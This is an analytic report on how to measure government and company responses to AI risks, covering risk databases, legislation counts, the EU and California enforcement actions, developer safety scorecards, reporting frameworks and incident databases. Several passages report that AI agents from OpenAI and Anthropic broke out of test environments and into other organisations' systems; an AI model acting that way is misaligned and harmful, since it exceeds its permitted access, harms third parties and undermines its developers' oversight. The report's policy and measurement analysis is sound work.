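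The uneven coverage of sectors is less worrying than it looks, because the Delphi panel mostly rated hotels and restaurants low on vulnerability and put information and national security, two of the best covered sectors, among the most vulnerable. Finance is the exception, since the panel also judged it highly vulnerable but it is not among the most covered sectors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative points out that consumer-facing and labour-intensive sectors get little attention although AI affects people there more immediately.

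The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that governments concentrate on controls late in a system's life instead of acting early. This may be partly an error, because the model does not reliably distinguish deployment from operation and tends to apply both labels too widely.

### How far the collection leans towards the United States

Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those are federal. The MIT team warns against treating them as representative of the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the great majority as "hard law", meaning legally binding obligations, but only 43 per cent of those are enacted, while 46 per cent are defunct and about 11 per cent are proposals. A count of all hard-law documents therefore mostly measures what American legislators have suggested.

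The way AGORA counts documents also distorts the results. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* explains that a document can be a whole law or one section of a larger one. It examines 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and the second part of the analysis notes that most were pieces of the annual acts that authorise defence spending. One defence act with 20 sections on AI would count 20 times, while a single long law on AI could count once. This may partly explain why national security ranks so high.

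An index should use only enacted documents, as the MIT dashboards already allow, and report each jurisdiction separately. The cell for the United States and fraud would then show whether any American law in force addresses AI-assisted fraud, regardless of how many bills mention it.

### A matrix of 21 instruments

In the forum analysis *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) examined far fewer texts and rated the strength of their provisions. The 21 instruments include the EU's AI Act, international declarations and companies' voluntary frameworks. Franklin scored each on 29 risks, using a different list from MIT's. A text scores 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it mentions the risk without operative provisions, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if its provisions are backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

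The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64. AI alignment and control risks had the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, 0.30. Franklin then merged the 29 risks into eight broader categories, which gives 168 cells. Of these, 58 per cent scored 0, 30 per cent scored 1, 10 per cent scored 2 and 2 per cent scored 3. Nearly all of the three or four cells that scored 3 were for the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

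Franklin alone chose the documents and scored them, selecting for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores, so others can check them, but a different selection would give a different average. For example, adding ten more declarations of principle would lower the average even if every law stayed the same.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Franklin writes that no company's framework scored 3 on any risk, yet gives one company's policy an average of 2.3 in two categories, which requires at least one risk in each to have scored 3. Franklin also writes that 2.3 is the highest category score in the matrix, which makes it unclear how any of the 168 merged cells could count as a 3. The 2 per cent is therefore best read as "very few".

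More generally, averaging across instruments can hide strong regulation in a single law. If one law fully regulated a risk and the other 20 texts ignored it, the risk would average 3/21, or 0.14, and appear almost ungoverned, even though people in the country with that law would be well covered. For an index, the highest score among each jurisdiction's binding laws is more useful than the average.

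The forum post *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* cites a much higher figure for enforcement. In the survey it cites, 30 per cent of 634 voluntary AI governance programmes publicly mention some way of enforcing or implementing their rules. The survey counted each programme once and accepted any mechanism, whereas Franklin looked for enforceable provisions on each kind of risk. A programme with a complaints procedure for biased hiring tools could therefore count towards the 30 per cent and still score 0 on most of Franklin's 29 risks.

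### From text to action

A score of 3 in Franklin's matrix means that a text provides for enforcement, whether or not anyone has enforced it. On the five-level scale for an index, an enacted law is best treated as a commitment and its use as a reported action. Passing a law could also count as an action, since companies sometimes change their behaviour before a regulator contacts them, but the evidence for that would have to come from the companies.

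The difference matters for a risk that became prominent in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must assess and limit the dangers those models create. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used this power that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

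In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of such requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

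By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A coder who read only the duty to reduce risks would fill in the EU's cell, and might not notice that the exemption could be a reason to leave it blank.

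California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true.

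Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. The court could count violations very differently, but on this count the orders would matter far more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size, and an index that recorded only fines would omit the orders.

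The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, neither of which mentions AI. AGORA excludes such laws, so a map of its documents would omit the legal basis for one of the strongest government responses of the year. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June over different dangers, also under general laws on consumer protection, negligence and nuisance.

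General laws can also be quicker to use. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* compares how long governments took to respond to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Italy used existing data protection law and acted after about 120 days. China's rules on generative AI took 258 days, an American executive order took 334, and agreement on the AI Act took 373, although the EU had been working on it since 2021.

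In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government early access to advanced models. It followed reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed. TechTarget sees this as part of a pattern in which security threats get immediate attention but problems such as concentrated power do not, partly because existing agencies already know how to handle security threats. Early access might help officials find a model that tends to break out of its environment. But the order covers access before release, and the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, which can take place well before that. For this risk, the order justifies a level no higher than "commitment" until there is evidence that officials have tested models for it.

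The EU and California both reach the level of reported action, but they acted very differently. California sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July. The European Commission sent its first questions within about six weeks but had not opened a formal investigation after 138 days. An index should therefore record the type and date of each step as well as the level.

### What country indices measure

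Several indices compare governments, but they organise their measures by principle, capacity or legislative activity instead of by risk. The same forum post describes three of them. The OECD.AI Index uses 28 indicators to track how far countries have put the OECD's AI principles into practice. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, uses about 40 indicators to compare whether 195 governments have what they need to govern and use AI. Stanford University's AI Index follows legislative proceedings in 75 countries.

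A country could score well on all three indices with a dozen AI laws, even if none of them covered tests inside a developer's laboratory. The indices can still help explain an empty cell, where a government has done nothing about a risk. A government that scores poorly on readiness may lack the staff or expertise to act, whereas a well-prepared one has probably chosen other priorities.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a better way to compare the laws themselves. Its taxonomy classifies rules by whether they cover the technology or particular uses, whether they cover the whole economy or one sector, and whether they apply before or after harm occurs. It also records how governments enforce them. An index could label each government's entries this way. The labels would show, for example, that the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks in advance, while California is using its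 general laws after harm occurs.

### Data that would measure government action

Legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose framework the forum post recommends, distinguishes between what a regulator does, how the regulated companies behave and whether the underlying problem shrinks. Coglianese considers the last the best indicator. For the break-ins, it would be the number of times agents escape per thousand tests. Only the developers could supply that number, while data on the regulator's own work are easier to get.

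| Data | What they would show | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and staff for AI oversight | Whether an agency can do what the law asks of it | Staff may spend most of their time promoting AI |
| Inspections and requests for information | How often the agency checks companies | Ten brief checks may find less than one thorough inspection |
| Dates on which investigations open and close | How quickly the agency acts | An agency may take on only easy cases |
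| Penalties and court orders | Whether violations have consequences | No penalties can mean full compliance or no enforcement |
| Testing agreements with developers | Which models officials can examine, and when | Officials may never run the tests or act on the results |

The post also suggests an "enforcement ratio", which could be defined as the share of known violations that lead to a penalty or an order. Under that definition, a regulator would look more effective if a company hid more incidents. For example, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a regulator had acted on nine of them, its ratio would be one in three using the public count and about one in nine using the count given to investigators.

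All these data would need to be broken down by risk. An agency with 100 staff for AI might assign 90 of them to privacy and none to agents that escape from tests, and the total would not show this. Regulators could label each inspection and penalty with a category from the MIT list when they record it, which would take much less work than having researchers reconstruct the information years later.

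## What scorecards of leading AI developers show

Scorecards rate far fewer companies than the MIT company review did, usually 9 to 16, but in much more depth, with dozens of indicators for each. Some also rely on graders who judge quality. If a developer writes that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a coder can record that as a reported action. A grader also considers which capabilities the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to bring them out, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results. This takes time and expertise, and two careful graders can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

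### The AI Safety Index

The most recent of these scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute chose the companies mainly for their models' capabilities, as measured by a public leaderboard, and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

The institute's staff collected research papers, model documentation, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions, mostly about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered earlier surveys.

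Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
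|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
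| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers explain which dangers they watch for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It has four indicators but counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing, which has ten. If existential safety were left out, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B-, and the top four companies would stay in the same order.

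The reviewers found serious gaps even among the leaders. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testers did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

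The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, announced in December 2024 (Hardin, *AI Safety Index Released*, 2024), covered six companies. Anthropic received a C, Meta failed and no other company did better than a D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The index covered seven companies in summer 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, 2025) and eight that winter, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025).

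Anthropic's score rose only from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.66 a year later. Over the same period, Meta's rose from 1.06 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F, which suggests that small changes in the lower grades don't mean much.

The fall in xAI's score is harder to dismiss, but changes in the index may explain some of it. The latest edition kept 35 indicators and added two to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in that domain, citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors. Not answering the survey also counted against the company, because taking part is one of the indicators.

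### The institute's position and the companies' replies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety and also campaigns on AI policy. Its *Policy and Research* page lists its work for AI legislation, a treaty on autonomous weapons and a new international agency to govern AI. When the latest grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" on the web page for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026). Four of the seven reviewers, including Krueger, also served on the first panel in 2024.

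Two of the indicators have little to do with a company's safety practices: whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. A company could test its models very well and fail both. But if the reviewers weighted the indicators in their domain equally, these two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall grade. The decision to give existential safety its own domain affects the grade much more.

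To limit bias, the Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to outside experts without conflicts of interest, applies the same search rules to every company, and gives reviewers a fixed description of each grade so that they don't rank the companies against one another. It also explains Chinese regulation to the reviewers, because Chinese developers publish fewer voluntary commitments but must follow binding rules, such as those on security assessments before release. The evidence and the completed surveys are public, so a company that disputes its grade can point to the passage it thinks the reviewers misread.

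The biggest weakness is that each reviewer's grades are confidential. A C in one domain could mean that every reviewer chose a C, or that half chose a B and half a D. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the result depends on who was on the panel. The reviewers also seem to have applied one indicator unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. If this was a bias, it worked against Anthropic, which came first.

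Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. Its models are open-weight, meaning customers can download the trained model, run it themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as monitoring how people use a model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can write one and test for dangerous capabilities before it releases the weights.

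### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second scorecard measures how much developers disclose, which limits what reviewers can grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. A company gets a point for publishing how much energy it used for training, whether the figure is high or low.

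Seven companies wrote their own reports for the research team. The team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for material people had missed. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

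IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. The average was 41. For an AI risk index, the results on risks and mitigations are the most useful:

| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| A list of mitigations built into the model | 8 |
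| Which risk each of these mitigations addresses | 5 |
| Tests of whether the mitigations work | 3 |

The five companies that match mitigations to risks are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The MIT team rarely found this information in corporate reports, so an index that left out model documentation would miss some of the best evidence. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also publish tests of whether their mitigations work.

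The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the latest change as companies scoring worse. But only nine indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Four companies with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 also entered the index for the first time. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, and the fall about half as large. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret, because in 2023 the researchers used only what was already public, whereas in 2024 companies could submit new information.

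Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its score is among the highest. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. But Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information in private, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. So a company could lose points for transparency while telling regulators more than before.

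### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 indicators using the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

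Companies scored highest on a promise to label AI-generated sound and images, with 14 of the 16 scoring 100 per cent. Half of the 16 don't make models that produce sound or images, so they met it without doing anything. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. They attribute this to the vague wording of the commitments, which also helps explain why two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

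Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which thieves could use to run it. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual results fit the lower figure.) A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies, a partly different group, disclosed their security measures, some only because the researchers had asked. So some of the zeros may have come from companies that protected their weights but didn't write about it.

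The study also doesn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. It has no scores from before 2023, and a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to make its effect clearer.

Safety frameworks contain more detailed promises, but no 2026 study appears to have systematically checked whether developers keep them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance are limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

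There is more evidence on how good the frameworks are as written. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every best practice found in the group would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The commitments are often too vague to tell whether a company has kept them. If a company promises stronger safeguards once its model gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon, the company can always say that the help isn't significant yet.

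Companies can also change a promise before it requires them to act. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, and now makes pausing depend partly on what its competitors do. Because a company that rewrites its framework this way may never break it, anyone checking compliance would need to compare each model release with the version in force on that day, and record changes to the framework separately.

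### Why the rankings differ

Four companies appear in all three scorecards. The last column of the table counts only the 17 transparency indicators on risks, mitigations in the model and monitoring after release.

| Company | AI Safety Index (score) | White House commitments | Transparency Index (place among the four) | Transparency about risks, mitigations and monitoring (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
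| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 1st | 11 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 3rd | 12 |
| Google | 2.01 | 77% | 2nd | 6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 4th | 3 |

Meta ranks last on all three scorecards, while OpenAI ranks second on the first, first on the second and third on the third. OpenAI leads Anthropic on the White House commitments by only one indicator out of 30, and the scorers disagreed too often for that difference to be meaningful.

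OpenAI ranks lower than Google on the Transparency Index because of the choice of indicators. Google disclosed more about how it acquired its training data (4 points out of 12, against 1 for OpenAI), access to its models and how it releases them, but OpenAI disclosed twice as much as Google on the 17 indicators closest to safety. When the scorecards cover similar subjects, they rank these two companies the same way.

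The choice of indicators also explains most of the disagreement about DeepSeek. The Safety Index puts DeepSeek far below Meta, but the Transparency Index puts it slightly above, largely because DeepSeek publishes more about the computing power it used. On the 17 safety-related indicators, DeepSeek has 2 points and Meta has 3. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation, because it has 4 of the 17 points, more than Meta, but comes last on the Safety Index. Three of Mistral's points are for monitoring, while the Safety Index gives more weight to having a safety framework, which Mistral lacks. The evidence for the Safety Index is also several months newer, and Meta published a more detailed framework before it was last graded.

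IBM shows that a company can score much higher on transparency than on other measures. It has the record score for transparency, but only 53 per cent on the White House commitments and zero for protecting model weights. IBM has little reason to guard the weights of its flagship model, because it gives them away. The Safety Index concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so IBM's absence from it is not a judgement on its safety either.

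Agreement between scorecards is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share contributors and material. Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study. The Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. If SaferAI misread a framework, that could lower a company's grade in both the index and the study.

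### Intentions, published practice and actual safety

Grades are weak evidence of what a company intends. The Future of Life Institute found that what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety doesn't match their companies' commercial behaviour or lobbying on new laws. Decisions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence, but they aren't always consistent. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, but it also weakened its promise to pause.

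The scorecards are much better at establishing what companies publish, and an AI risk index could use much of this information directly. A whistleblowing policy or a promise of outside audits would count as a commitment, and published results from a company's own tests would count as a reported action. Few entries would reach the top level, verification by an outsider, because developers often pay their outside testers or limit what the testers can publish. Even a good policy may not describe what happens in practice. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

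High grades also don't show that a company's work is safe. The break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades, came to light after evidence collection for the latest Safety Index had ended. OpenAI had come first for risk assessment, but the reviewers had mainly graded how widely it tested its models, which doesn't show whether the tests are properly contained. The break-ins don't prove that the ranking was wrong, since companies that test more also discover more failures.

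Testing the models directly gives better evidence of how they behave. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ greatly in how they act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. On the Transparency Index, however, developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than other developers. Much of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, so the two results may largely concern different companies. Still, a developer can publish a great deal about a model that behaves badly, so an index should keep test results and disclosure scores in separate entries.

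## What reporting schemes and incident records add

Company reports and safety policies vary so much in form that two companies doing the same thing can look very different. If every company answered the same questions, an index could compare them more fairly. Incident records help in a different way, since they can show that a measure failed even though the company had honestly reported using it.

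### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main common questionnaire comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began at its 2023 summit. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework of 39 open questions, which organisations can answer publicly to explain how they follow the code.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first round of reporting for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of these organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now shows 25 organisations.

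The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Some of the best-known developers had the staff to answer in detail but instead linked to policies they had already published, on pages that may later change.

The wording of the questions was part of the problem. Many took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies replied that they did. On privacy, for example, they confirmed that they had policies but rarely explained how they removed personal details from training data. They described testing programmes without giving error rates or other results.

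Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in use from measures they were planning or piloting, which is the most damaging finding for an index. The five-level scale counts the former as reported actions and the latter as commitments. A coder who can't tell which one a company means has to choose commitment, the lower level, and may underrate companies that already use the measures.

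Scoring these reports could also lead fewer organisations to volunteer them. Bogen and colleagues write that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, which objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Companies may also resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The next review was to include reports submitted by 1 September.

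The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, replaces many of the open questions with tick-boxes, which should make the answers much easier to count. For example, a researcher could count the companies that tick "independent third-party red teaming" (outsiders attacking a company's systems to find weaknesses) instead of interpreting a differently written paragraph from each one. The form also marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers, and adds questions about AI agents.

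But Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can still complete the form without linking a mitigation to a risk. The question on how a company manages risks has a table where it lists its practices for each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to operation. Suppose a company that makes a customer-service chatbot writes "red teaming" beside testing and "monitoring" beside operation. It has answered the question, but readers can't tell whether the testers were looking for fraud, toxic content or leaks of customers' data.

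Some answers do imply which risk a practice addresses. The form has separate questions on privacy, copyright, cybersecurity and the labelling of AI-generated content, so a coder could reasonably count encryption as a measure against loss of privacy. For the general measures, the OECD could add two columns to its table, one for the risk each practice addresses and one for the date the practice came into use. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets a precedent by requiring organisations to list every control and justify including or excluding it.

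Nobody verifies the answers, so even a perfect form would contain only what companies report about themselves. Most of the questions on incidents are about procedures, such as whether a company keeps internal records of how it dealt with incidents. A company can answer these without revealing how many incidents it had or how long it took to tell anyone.

### How incidents get into a database

Outsiders have tried to fill that gap by collecting incidents themselves, mostly from the press. Three of the largest public collections work as follows.

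| Record | How incidents get in | What it contains | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public submits reports and editors review them | Harms and near-harms involving AI, defined broadly | 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database | The same incidents, sorted by risk, cause and severity | 1,600 |
| OECD monitor | Software scans news articles | Incidents, plus "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm | About 17,000 by September 2026 |

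The AI Incident Database is intentionally broad, with examples of incidents ranging from a self-driving car killing a pedestrian to a trading algorithm causing a market crash. It can attach many news reports to one incident, so a famous case is not counted dozens of times.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify each incident in the AI Incident Database under the MIT risk categories, based on the incident's reports. This makes the records much easier to link to an index. The tracker takes all its incidents from that database, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm the records.

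The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) has roughly ten times as many entries, largely because it searches automatically and includes hazards. In September 2026 its hazards included an Australian bank chief's warning about AI and job cuts, and an argument between two commentators over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin, though neither describes anything that went wrong. The software can also merge unrelated events. One entry combines the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a copyright lawsuit over news articles.

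Sorting incidents is difficult for people too. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. After the team rewrote some of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's classifications matched the reviewers' final joint answers at least as well as the reviewers' had matched each other. The team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones, and the team plans to test it on a larger set.

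People compiling an index can therefore use the tracker to find incidents that belong in a row, but they should read the case before relying on its severity rating. They should also expect some rows to stay almost empty, because incident databases depend on news stories about particular events. When a cloned voice tricks a mother into paying a ransom, the story has a date and a victim. The slow concentration of power in a few companies produces little that a database can record in this way, however serious it becomes.

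### Why the count rises

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 they had already passed the total for the whole of 2024. It is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more harmful. The number of recorded incidents, however, is the product of three quantities:

$$N = U \times h \times s$$

Here $U$ is how much people use AI, $h$ is the number of harms per use, and $s$ is the share of harms that the database records. Suppose use doubles, harms per use halve, and the database records 15 per cent of harms instead of 10. The count rises by 50 per cent, although the total number of harms is unchanged.

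AI use has grown. According to official figures cited by Saeri and colleagues, 33 per cent of US companies with at least 250 employees used AI in January 2026, and 42 per cent did in August. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more press coverage lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could simply mean that journalists are writing more about AI in general.

The editors' own work also changes the share of incidents that gets recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's February roundup covers 108 for November to January, and the May roundup covers 109 for February to April. The number then rose to 148 for May to July 2026.

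Atherton's August roundup explains why that jump is not a measure of harm. After reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Others describe old incidents, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland that involved facial recognition. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

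Late additions also change the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. A researcher comparing this year's total with last year's should download both on the same day, but the recent year will still be less complete.

Harm may still be rising. Thompson tells officials that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, so the true number could be growing faster than the recorded one. To find out, researchers would need to search the same sources in the same way each year and divide the number of incidents they find by some measure of use, such as miles driven by robotaxis. For most uses of AI, no such measure is public.

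### Duties to report, and who sees the reports

Compulsory reports could solve part of this problem, because they don't depend on a journalist hearing about the case. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now require them from developers of the most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations |
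| What they must report | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
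| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| What the public sees | Nothing by default | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |

Most deployers have no equivalent duty. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. Saeri and colleagues add that European financial companies must report major computer failures to regulators, and that a similar American law for critical infrastructure is not yet in force. Those rules would cover an AI system that took down a bank's payments, but probably not one that wrongly refused people loans without disrupting service.

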